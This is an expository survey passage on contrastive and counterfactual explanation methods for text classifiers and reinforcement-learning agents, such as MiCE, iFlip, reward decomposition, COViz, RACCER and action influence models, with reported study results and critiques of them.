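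MiCE changed the classifier's answer for every film review in the test, for 99% of newsgroup posts and for 92 to 95% of reading-comprehension questions. The edits altered about 17 to 19% of the words in the reviews and a third of the words in the reading-comprehension texts. Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with people's edits of the same 76 reviews. MiCE changed 18% of the words and people changed 15%, but MiCE's edits included only about 30% of the words that people had changed. A text, like the loan application, can evidently have several good counterfactuals.

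One of MiCE's edits exposed a flaw in the classifier. A reviewer had praised a war film at length and ended with "7/10". When MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" and left the praise alone, the classifier's output switched to "negative". Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that altered at most 5% of a review, and found that MiCE replaced numerical ratings far more often than their frequency would predict. The classifier seems to classify some reviews by their score rather than their text. A description of how good and bad reviews differ would not have revealed this.

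The method is limited in practice because it takes about 15 seconds to edit each review and does not guarantee that every change is necessary.

Wu and colleagues (2021) built Polyjuice by training GPT-2 on pairs of original and altered sentences. It writes variants of any sentence, optionally following a code such as "negation". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that the model being explained is used only after the variants are written, when the explainer keeps those that change its prediction most. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) add in *TIGTEC* that Polyjuice needs existing counterfactuals to learn from, which are not available for every task.

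Newer methods skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model for a counterfactual. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares two of these with three older methods, using 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. One dataset is for classifying whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and the other is for classifying whether a sentence answers a question. HotFlip and CLOSS both have access to the classifier's gradients. HotFlip swaps in whichever words affect the classifier most, while CLOSS considers only replacements that are plausible according to a language model. FIZLE prompts GPT-4-Turbo, and its "guided" version first asks which words are important. *Perplexity* measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower numbers suggest more natural writing.

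| Method | Reviews: answer changed | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: answer changed | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

The language models' counterfactuals were better written but worse as explanations. On the question dataset, most of GPT-4-Turbo's fluent counterfactuals did not change the classifier's answer, and even fewer did when it was asked to identify the important words first. The words that look important to one model may not be the ones another relies on. An invalid counterfactual of this kind can do more harm than a clumsy valid one, because a reader who trusts it forms a false belief about the classifier.

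The obvious remedy is to check each attempt and try again if it fails. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) do this in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* with a method called iFlip. A language model writes a counterfactual and the classifier labels it. If the label isn't the intended one, the language model revises its attempt using feedback, and the process stops at the first success. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or the language model's own written criticism.

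With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer and written criticism as feedback, iFlip changed the classifier's answer for 90% of news articles, compared with 42% for FIZLE. For film reviews, the figures were 99.6% and 92%. The hardest task was again judging how two sentences relate. By editing the second sentence, iFlip changed the answer in 68% of cases and FIZLE in 53%. Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all their settings and three rival methods, iFlip made 79% more successful changes, with a 5% loss of similarity to the original. Similarity fell more for the news articles, from 0.71 with FIZLE to 0.53 with iFlip.

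Retrying seems to matter more than the feedback. With a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, generating the text, FIZLE's single attempt succeeded for 31% of news articles. iFlip's loop reached 74% without any feedback, about the same as with written criticism, and 79% with feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words. Raters preferred iFlip, giving it 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction against 2.9 for FIZLE, but there were only three raters and ten articles.

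### Templates and narrators

A reader given an edited text still has to compare it with the original and work out what the difference means. To explain the difference in a sentence, a designer can write a template with blanks for the computed difference, or have a language model put that difference into words.

A template for the loan might read: "The bank refused your application because you lack ___ and ___. If you had both, the bank would have approved it." The program fills the blanks with "verified identity" and "sufficient income" and cannot add any other reason. Designers of game-playing agents also use sentences of this kind. But this template cannot express the route through a guarantor and savings, which needs three blanks, and it gives the same answer to an applicant who already knows that her identity check failed. The wording also sounds equally confident whether the content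 is right or wrong. In Hendricks and colleagues' template, a mistaken claim about a bird's wings reads as smoothly as a correct one.

A narrator can meet more of the conversational view's requirements, because it can leave out what the applicant knows, choose simpler words and answer her next question. But it can also make things up. Given the same two missing features, a language model might write that the bank refused her because she would struggle to repay without an income. Many people would expect a bank to reason this way, but the loan rule contains nothing about repayment.

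Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, took an intermediate approach, in which a language model fills the blanks in a fixed frame. For a question about whether someone who wants the sweeter snack eats peanuts or raisins, the frame "P are ___ while Q are ___" might become "Peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet." A second language model then chooses an answer, given the question and several such sentences. The frames came from people's own explanations. In a pilot study, ten people explained their answers without being told how, and explicitly contrasted the two options in 76% of the questions from one dataset and 64% from the other. That supports the view that people explain by contrast, though questions that name two options make contrasts more likely.

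The contrastive sentences raised the second model's accuracy without further training, from 54.8% to 60.3% on the first dataset, which tests what a pronoun or blank refers to, and from 62.6% to 73.4% on the second, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Raters found them more helpful than the question-and-answer clarifications of an earlier method, by 43% to 23% on the first dataset and 33% to 28% on the second. But they judged only 43% of the contrastive sentences on the first dataset and 39% on the second to be factually correct or likely true. In one example, Ian eats Dennis's menudo, a tripe soup, because one of them despises eating intestine. The language model wrote that Dennis is a vegetarian and Ian a carnivore, though nothing in the question supports this.

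Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether the second model relied on the contrast by reversing it, so that peanuts became sweet and raisins salty. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.6% on the first dataset and from 73.4% to 69.5% on the second. Even with the reversed contrasts, the model kept about half of its gain over having no explanation on the first dataset and nearly two thirds on the second. The model used the contrast to some extent, but a reader who took the sentence about salt and sugar as its reason for choosing raisins would often be mistaken.

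The ratings measure truth about the world, not how often a narrator misreports a computed explanation. But they do show that a language model can still make things up when it fills in the blanks of a contrastive frame. A designer who wants a narrator's flexibility can borrow the loop from iFlip and check each draft against the computation. A program could list the features the draft mentions and send the draft back if any of them is missing from the computed difference. It could also rerun the loan program to test a claim such as "with a verified identity and sufficient income, you would have been approved." These checks would catch an invented phone contract but not the sentence about repayment, which mentions only the applicant's income and makes no testable prediction. When a language model explains its own decision, there may be no separate computation to check the draft against.

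## The case for comparing what an agent's actions lead to

The loan program makes a single decision, but a reinforcement learning agent makes a series of them, and each action affects which state it faces next. Researchers therefore often explain an agent's action by comparing the outcomes the agent predicts for it with those it predicts for the alternative. For example, a taxi agent may turn left because turning right would have led it into a traffic jam ten minutes later.

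### Why classifier methods do not carry over directly

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that finding the smallest change to a state that changes an agent's action often doesn't reveal the reason for the action. Any of the earlier searches could find such a change, because an agent's neural network takes in a state and outputs an action, much as a classifier takes in an application and outputs a decision.

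One problem is that the cause of an action may lie in the past or the future. In one example, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. It moves right because it picked up the blue key earlier and the blue lock is to the right. The cause may also be something other than a feature of the state, such as the agent's current goal. A passenger whose taxi takes a long route might want to know that it is collecting someone else on the way, and that it would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver her first.

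The foil is also often a whole plan or policy rather than a single action. Many passengers would ask why a self-driving car took one route instead of another, but few would ask why it changed its steering angle by one degree.

Finally, when states follow one another, the distance between them can't be measured by features alone, because two states may have nearly the same features and still be many actions apart. In the strategy game StarCraft, an agent might have attacked if it had had an army, but a player who wants to reach that state must first build one. The agent also learned by trial and error, so no training set defines which states are realistic.

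Another problem is that a model-free agent cannot predict what a rejected action would have led to. Researchers have dealt with this by training a separate model of the environment, splitting the agent's reward estimates into parts, or running the alternative in a simulator. Action influence models, the subject of the next section, use a causal graph instead.

### Turning a question into a policy

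In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) let the user choose the foil. Their agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right. Walking through forest carries a small penalty, and a trap or a monster ends the run. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

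To answer, the explainer needs a policy that follows the user's plan but also covers states the user didn't mention. Van der Waa and colleagues build one from the agent's *action values*, its estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the agent's learned value for action a in state s, Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user named, and Q_f is the value the foil policy uses. Suppose the agent values going up at 5 and going right at 3. Any bonus above 2 for going right makes the foil policy go right. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. Because the sum still includes the agent's own values, the foil policy can depart from the user's plan where another action brings more reward in the long run.

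The explainer then simulates both policies for a set number of steps. This requires a model of how the environment responds to actions, which the designer has to train separately if none exists. Coordinates and rewards would mean little to the user, so small classifiers translate them into concepts such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". The explainer removes the consequences that both policies share and puts the rest into a template.

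If the separate model mispredicts how the monster moves, the user hears about a future that would not have happened. Van der Waa and colleagues describe two ways to simulate the future. The simpler one follows only the most probable next state at each step, so a step with a one-in-five chance of ending in a trap would look safe. The other keeps the possible paths and their probabilities, but the result is harder to put in a sentence.

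In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid and picked the one they found more helpful. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best single action on such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study also measured only people's preferences, not whether they understood the agent better.

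A later study casts some doubt on leaving out what the two policies share. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a policy the reader already knows. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were the same length or shorter, and no less effective when they were longer. A contrastive description can be shorter, but the reader has to remember the other policy to use it.

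### Splitting the value of an action

A model-free agent does have a summary of the future in its action values. An action's value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action once and then follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. But this single number doesn't show the reasons behind it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) point out that the reward is often a sum of meaningful parts. In the video game Dota 2, for example, one agent's reward combined more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Juozapaitis and colleagues train the agent to keep a separate value for each type of reward, then compare two actions by subtracting one action's values from the other's.

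Suppose the agent on the grid has two types of reward, one for getting to the goal quickly and one that penalises danger. All the numbers here are invented:

| Action | Travel | Danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Up minus right | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The agent goes up rather than right because the gain in safety (4) outweighs the loss from a slower journey (2). The totals alone would show only that up is better by 2.

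With ten types of reward, a full list of differences would be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it. They take the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Then they add the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why each of those advantages is needed. Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1, and disadvantages of 6 and 0.5. The disadvantages add up to 6.5, so the advantage of 5 is not enough alone, but 5 and 3 together are. The disadvantage of 6 is enough to show that the 3 is needed, because 6 is more than 5. The user sees three differences instead of five.

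The parts make sense together only if they are all calculated for the same future actions. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each part as if the agent cared about nothing else. In one grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall, although moving up would have won the treasure and ended the game. HRA calculated the value for gold as if the agent would go on to fetch gold after hitting the wall, and the value for treasure as if it would go on to fetch the treasure, so the total counted both. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the action with the highest total and then updating every part on the assumption that the agent will take it. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when there are few enough states to list in a table.

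In the game Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a rocket. Designers often add "shaping" rewards to guide learning, such as a reward for being close to the landing pad. The decomposition showed that the agent chose its actions almost entirely based on these rewards, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. It also revealed large positive values for types of reward that can only be penalties, an error the researchers traced to the training procedure. These are case studies by experts inspecting their own agents, so they are evidence that the method helps with debugging, but little evidence about whether it helps other users.

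The method also has to be part of training, so it can't be applied directly to an agent that is already trained. And a user can't tell from a danger score of −5 whether the agent would have met a monster or a trap.

### Showing the alternative

A video can show the missing events. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method for explaining an agent that drives a car on a simulated motorway. At a chosen moment, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it drive as usual for seven more steps. The user sees the actual car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle moving away from it. An action value summarises the same scenario, in which the agent takes one different action and then behaves normally, so the video complements the decomposed rewards.

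Amitai and colleagues tested this with three agents, each trained to put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. Participants saw four scenes per agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent weighted more heavily. Each participant saw one type of explanation in the first study and all three in the second, where the combination always came last.

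| Explanation | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies, while the difference between the two methods was not significant. Practice may have contributed to the combination's advantage in the second study, but it cannot explain the advantage in the first. The scores for the single methods are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues call them better than random, but their sample question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

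In the second study, participants did best with the combination, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first. One participant called the combination too confusing.

COViz changes only one action, and the agent can often undo the change immediately. When Amitai and colleagues chose scenes by how much the agent's action values differed, the car tended to steer straight back and the two videos looked almost identical. So they chose scenes where the two paths ended in states with very different values. The second-best action may also differ from the one the user has in mind. Someone who wants to know why the car didn't stay in the left lane throughout needs a foil policy like van der Waa and colleagues', or at least a longer forced sequence.

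### Changing what the agent observes

Other researchers stay closer to the classifier methods and change the state until the agent acts differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) does this for Atari games, where the state is an image of the screen. In an example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots. With one enemy removed from the image, it moves right, which suggests that the enemy mattered to its choice.

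Changing pixels directly could produce meaningless noise, so they train a network, the generator, to redraw the screen from two inputs: a compressed code for the image and the agent's probabilities for each action. If the code contained everything needed to redraw the screen, the generator could do so without using the probabilities. To prevent this, they train the code so that another network cannot predict the agent's action from it. The generator must then get any information about the action from the probabilities. To make a counterfactual, they adjust the agent's internal representation of the screen until the other action becomes likely, then give the generator the new probabilities.

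In their user study, people without machine learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent with these images than with similar images from the actual game or with no explanation. But the images can contain errors. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces one from the game Ms. Pac-Man that is meant to show when the agent would move left instead of right, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the image.

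Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the task as image translation. They sort screens by the action the agent took and train a network to turn a "move right" screen into a similar "move left" screen. This requires the agent's recorded screens and actions, but no access to its internal workings. Compared with Olson and colleagues' method, it changed the agent's decision more reliably, altered less of the image and took less time. It also significantly improved people's understanding of the agents' strategies. However, participants were not satisfied with the explanations, which did not help them judge how far to trust the agents.

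Gajcin and Dusparic object that both methods treat the agent as a classifier. A counterfactual screen may look similar to the real one but be many moves away, or impossible to reach. Their method, RACCER, searches sequences of actions that start from a real state, and measures distance by the number of actions. It also prefers counterfactuals that the agent's policy is likely to reach and that don't depend on luck.

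Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared the two approaches on a more practical task. A self-adaptive system adjusts its own operation as conditions change, and theirs moved bicycles between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with lists of numbers and tested it against three versions of RACCER on 100 states. The original version searches a tree of possible actions. The two faster versions use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate sequences. One searches forward from the current state, and the other looks back at what could have gone differently.

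| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER, forward | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER, backward | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

All four found a counterfactual for 99% of the states. GANterfactual-RL is fast only after many hours of training, and nearly a fifth of its counterfactuals broke a basic rule, for example by placing more bicycles at a station than it has room for. RACCER avoids this because every state it considers is generated by the simulator. The comparison involved no users and counted any change of action as a success. But an operator who asks why the system sent bicycles to one station rather than another would need a search for that foil.

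### Changing a few past actions

After a treatment fails, a doctor may want to know which decisions would have made a difference. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method that considers action sequences differing from the recorded one in at most k places and looks for the one that would have led to the best outcome. This explains the outcome, whether a person or a program made the decisions, but not why the person or program chose those actions.

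Chance makes it hard to know what a different action would have led to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of patients improve after a therapy session on theme A and 80% after one on theme B. If a patient had theme A and did not improve, her chance of improving with theme B is not necessarily 80%, because her failure to improve is evidence about how she responds to therapy. If everyone who improves with A would also improve with B, then B helps an extra 20% of patients, out of the 40% whom A fails, and her chance is 50%. If B works for everyone whom A fails, her chance is 100%. Both possibilities fit the same success rates, and nobody can rerun her session with theme B to find out which is true.

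Tsirtsis and colleagues settle the matter by assumption. As in the earlier savings example, they infer the unexplained part of what happened and keep it fixed while they change the action. Their model, the *Gumbel-Max* structural causal model, gives each possible next state s′ a score:

log P(s′ | s, a) + U(s′)

P is the probability of reaching s′ from state s after action a, and U(s′) is a random number drawn from a particular bell-like distribution. The state with the highest score occurs. The explainer works out which values of U are consistent with what happened, then uses them to recalculate the scores for the other action. This guarantees *counterfactual stability*, which means the state that occurred would also have occurred under the other action unless that action makes some other state relatively more likely. In the therapy example, a patient who improved with A would certainly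 have improved with B, and a patient who did not improve with A would have had a 50% chance of improving with B.

Trying every sequence would take too long, so they use *dynamic programming*, which solves the last step first and works backwards. Let h(s, r, c) be the best average reward obtainable from state s over the last r steps with at most c changes. It is the larger of two quantities:

- Keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + the average of h(s′, r − 1, c)
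- Switch to the best alternative a′: R(s, a′) + the average of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the immediate reward, and the averages run over the possible next states s′. Switching uses up one of the allowed changes. Given the model, this procedure always finds the best answer. Because the values of U are not known exactly, it produces a policy whose changes may differ depending on how the alternative history unfolds.

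Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, using five levels of severity and eleven session themes. Allowing three changes improved the average outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%, and the method recommended replacing some sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on increasing activity, especially around the time the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible. But a different assumption about chance could have produced different recommendations, and the researchers did not show the explanations to the therapists.

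Their method also requires a short list of possible actions, which rules out decisions such as how much insulin to inject. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) remove this restriction. They add up the size of each change relative to the original action, rather than counting changed actions, and train a policy to maximize reward minus a penalty for that total. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, one recorded hour of treatment had a reward of 12.8, and slightly different doses raised it to 13.7. The designer can also require a particular action in certain states, such as a prescribed dose when blood sugar is low.

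Dong and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts beat the recorded run. In Lunar Lander, the method managed this for 81% of runs, compared with 61% for rerunning the original policy. Success fell to 31% with a rule that switched the engines off whenever the rocket was barely moving sideways. On the diabetes task, all versions beat the original policy. The test sets were small, with 12 runs for Lunar Lander and 18 for diabetes.

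Dong and colleagues' method needs no causal model, which they present as an advantage. But without one, they cannot hold chance events fixed, and every attempt is a fresh run from the same starting point. In a random environment, a run with different doses may turn out better because of the doses or because of luck, and the patient's doctor could not tell which.

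## The case for causal chains in model-free reinforcement learning

A model-free agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning how, but the people who build or watch it often know. Anyone who has played StarCraft II knows that barracks produce soldiers and that soldiers destroy enemy buildings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people write this knowledge down as a causal graph, which a program can then use to explain the agent's actions.

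The case for causal chains draws on two ideas from psychology. One is that people make sense of events through a mental model of causes and effects, which also lets them imagine what would have happened otherwise. The other, from a 1997 study by John McClure and Denis Hilton, is that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action.

The closest thing an agent has to a goal is its reward. A reward is only a number, so Madumal and colleagues describe the goal in terms of the events that produce the reward, such as destroying enemy units. They then explain an action by the steps that lead from it to those events.

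### A causal graph with actions on its links

An *action influence model* is a structural causal model in which every link is associated with an action. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it, instead of a single equation.

Madumal and colleagues use a simplified StarCraft II match with four actions and nine state variables. The graph includes these links:

- Building a supply depot: workers → supply depots
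- Training marines: supply depots and barracks → own units
- Attacking: own units → destroyed enemy units and buildings

Marines are basic soldiers, and supply depots raise the limit on how many the agent can have.

People draw the graph, and the program learns the equations while the agent trains. At every step, it records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then samples random batches of these records and fits each equation by regression, using only the records in which the agent took the matching action. For example, a record of building a depot updates only the equation that predicts depots from workers. This is easier than learning a full model of the environment because the graph already shows which variables affect which. The equations also only need to be accurate enough for an explanation, not for planning.

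To answer "Why did you do that?", the program follows the links from the action to the reward. A long chain could overwhelm the listener, so the explanation includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the last variable before the reward, and the reward itself. If a chain ran from minerals to barracks to marines to destroyed units, the explanation would leave out the barracks. The program shortens the chain in the same way for every listener, because Madumal and colleagues assume that it has no information about what the listener already knows.

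### Why supply depots rather than barracks?

In their main example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units of its own. It builds another depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks.

The program traces a chain for each action. One chain runs from depots to the agent's own units to destroyed units and buildings, and the other runs from barracks through the same later steps. The program then uses the equations to calculate a counterfactual state, which Madumal and colleagues describe as the optimal conditions for choosing barracks. This state differs from the actual one only in having 3 depots.

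The program follows Lipton's difference condition and explains only what differs, so it contrasts 1 depot with 3. The formula printed for this step would keep the overlapping values, but the text and the example make clear that they should be removed. A template turns the result into a sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence leaves out both numbers, so the player doesn't learn that 3 depots would have been enough.

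Madumal and colleagues do not show how the equations produce the 3. By their definition, the program recalculates only the variables that the rejected action affects, and in the causal chain they give, building barracks does not affect the number of depots. The answer is sensible StarCraft advice, but its key number is hard to check.

### Whether the explanations help people predict the agent

If the equations can't predict the agent's next action, they are unlikely to help a person understand the agent. Madumal and colleagues tested the equations' predictions in six environments. The program predicts a new value for each variable, finds the variable that would change most, and predicts that the agent will take the matching action. They acknowledge that this only approximates how the agent chooses.

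With linear regression, the guesses were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% in BipedalWalker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot. Actions there can take any value within a range, but the model can only handle a fixed list of actions. Using neural networks for the equations made little difference in most environments.

They then recruited 120 people online and divided them equally into four groups. The first group saw no explanations. The second saw "relevant variable" explanations from an earlier method, which state that an action is likely to increase some variable. The third saw the normal causal explanations, and the fourth saw more detailed causal explanations that broke actions into smaller steps. After watching five clips of the agent and asking "why" and "why not" questions about them, participants predicted its next action in eight new clips. They got 2 points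 for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

The groups' average scores differed significantly (p = 0.003, meaning that differences this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if the explanations had no effect). The table also shows the p-values for pairs of groups.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | p, compared with none | p, compared with relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
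| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 | – |
| None | 8.53 | – | – |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations did barely better. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the result was still significant. With that scoring, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people without explanations. The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline, which fits the idea that extra steps distract people.

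Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. They also made better predictions with the causal explanations, but they did not rate their own understanding of the agent significantly higher, and there was no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case understanding it better should not have made people trust it more.

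### Explaining what an action makes possible

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers revised the model for two reasons.

The first came from a study of how people explain the agent's behaviour in their own words. Thirty people watched it play, then predicted its next action in eight new clips and explained each prediction. The researchers sorted the contents of the 240 explanations by theme. People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by time, usually a future action. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". The task may have encouraged people to mention future actions, because they wrote each explanation just after predicting the agent's next one.

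Psychologists call this pattern an *opportunity chain*: A enables B, and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the next day the ice causes someone to slip. The *distal action* is the later action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks.

The other reason was that the equations describe how the environment responds to actions, not how the agent chooses between them. An explanation based on the equations shows why building a depot would be a good idea, but the agent may have built it for a different reason.

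To get closer to the agent's policy, the researchers train a surrogate on records of its states and actions. The surrogate is a small decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. They limit the number of end points to the number of available actions, so that a person can read it. Even so, the tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations did in all six environments:

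| Environment | Equations (best version) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

To answer a "why" question, the program collects the tests that led the tree to the action, then drops any variable that isn't on the action's causal chain. Suppose the tree chose a supply depot after testing how many units and barracks the agent had. Barracks are not on the chain from depots to victory in the hand-drawn graph, so the explanation mentions only the units. This makes the explanation shorter, but if the tree imitates the agent well, it also omits part of the real basis for the choice.

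For a "why not" question, the program searches for a small change that makes the tree choose the other action. In the researchers' example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build more barracks. The tree chooses a depot when the agent has at most 5 units and more than 2 barracks. The program starts with the last test and moves the value 0.01 past the boundary, from 3 barracks to 1.99. The tree now chooses barracks, so the program contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99 in its explanation.

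This applies the smallest-change method again, this time to a copy of the agent. Barracks come in whole numbers, so instead of citing 1.99 barracks, it would be better to say that the agent would have built barracks if it had had two or fewer. The reason also differs from the one in the earlier example, which was that the agent had too few depots.

Finally, a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. The researchers train it on recorded games, using the next action on the causal chain as the correct answer. The explanation includes the prediction only if the predicted action belongs to the current action's chain.

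In another example, the agent trains marines and the user again asks why it didn't build barracks. The older model would answer that training marines gives the agent more units, which it needs to destroy the enemy. The new answer is that the agent has fewer units than "the optimal number 18", so training marines is more desirable because it enables an attack.

The distal action makes this explanation more informative, but the number is wrong. In the researchers' own calculation, the agent has 10 units and the counterfactual value is 5. Putting 5 into the template would make the sentence false, since 10 is not less than 5. The word "optimal" is also misleading, because the value only marks the point where the tree's choice changes.

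### When distal explanations helped

A study of 90 people compared distal explanations, the earlier causal explanations and no explanations. Each person saw all three types, one per scenario, and made four predictions in each scenario. In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks an enemy. In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant construct buildings on separate parts of a map so that together they can produce an elite unit.

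| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal | p, distal compared with causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | 0.297 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.095 |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | below 0.001 |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. Causal explanations did less well than in the first study. They were significantly better than no explanation only in the adversarial scenario, and on only one of the two statistical tests (p = 0.019 and p = 0.056). With 30 people and four predictions per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

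The large gain in the collaborative scenario is hard to compare with the other results because participants answered a different question. They were asked "What would you do next?" and chose the action that would best support the agent. An explanation that names the upcoming action may nearly give away the answer. Such an explanation would still be useful to a teammate, but the gain might not show that the teammate understands the agent's policy any better.

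The ratings followed the same pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 42% gave distal explanations the top rating for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones. In the other two scenarios, only one of the eight rating comparisons was significant.

### Learning the graph from data

Both models require a person to draw the causal graph, which is manageable with nine variables and four or five actions, but the researchers acknowledge that it may be infeasible in larger domains. The graph also limits the reasons an explanation can include. If an agent won by exploiting a bug that its designers didn't know about, the explanation would still cite only variables in the graph, such as marines and barracks.

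Several researchers have tried to learn the graph instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists two early attempts, by Volodin in 2021 and by Herlau and Larsen in 2022. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) object that Volodin's graph helps people understand the environment but not the agent's behaviour, and they intend their own graph to help with both.

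Yu and colleagues look for links from the current state and action to each variable in the next state. They draw a link only if the first variable still helps to predict the second when all the other current variables are known. For example, the number of supply depots tends to grow over the course of a game, so a simple correlation would link depots to time. But time doesn't help to predict the next number of depots once the current number is known, along with whether the agent is building another. When Yu and colleagues left out this test, the model produced a false link between time and depots.

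They then train networks that weight each link according to the action. This gives each action its own graph without dividing the data among the actions, and it also works for continuous actions such as setting a throttle. In an environment built to contain misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies. Learning each action's graph separately recovered 97.0%, and using the weights without the test recovered 90.0%.

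In a StarCraft task where the agent must produce as many marines as possible, the learned graph gave a good explanation for building supply depots, without anyone having to supply the rules. The agent needs one depot before it can build barracks, and more depots to support more marines. But the graph had no link between workers and money, so a user who trusted it would conclude that workers don't matter for income, although they collect the minerals that pay for everything. The link was missing because the agent had rarely tried building more workers, and the data contained too little evidence of the effect.

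The researchers also had to choose six variables by hand, since the game provides hundreds, and they did not test the explanations on users. In this task the agent used the causal model to learn its policy, so it was no longer model-free. However, they also fit a model to an already trained LunarLander agent.

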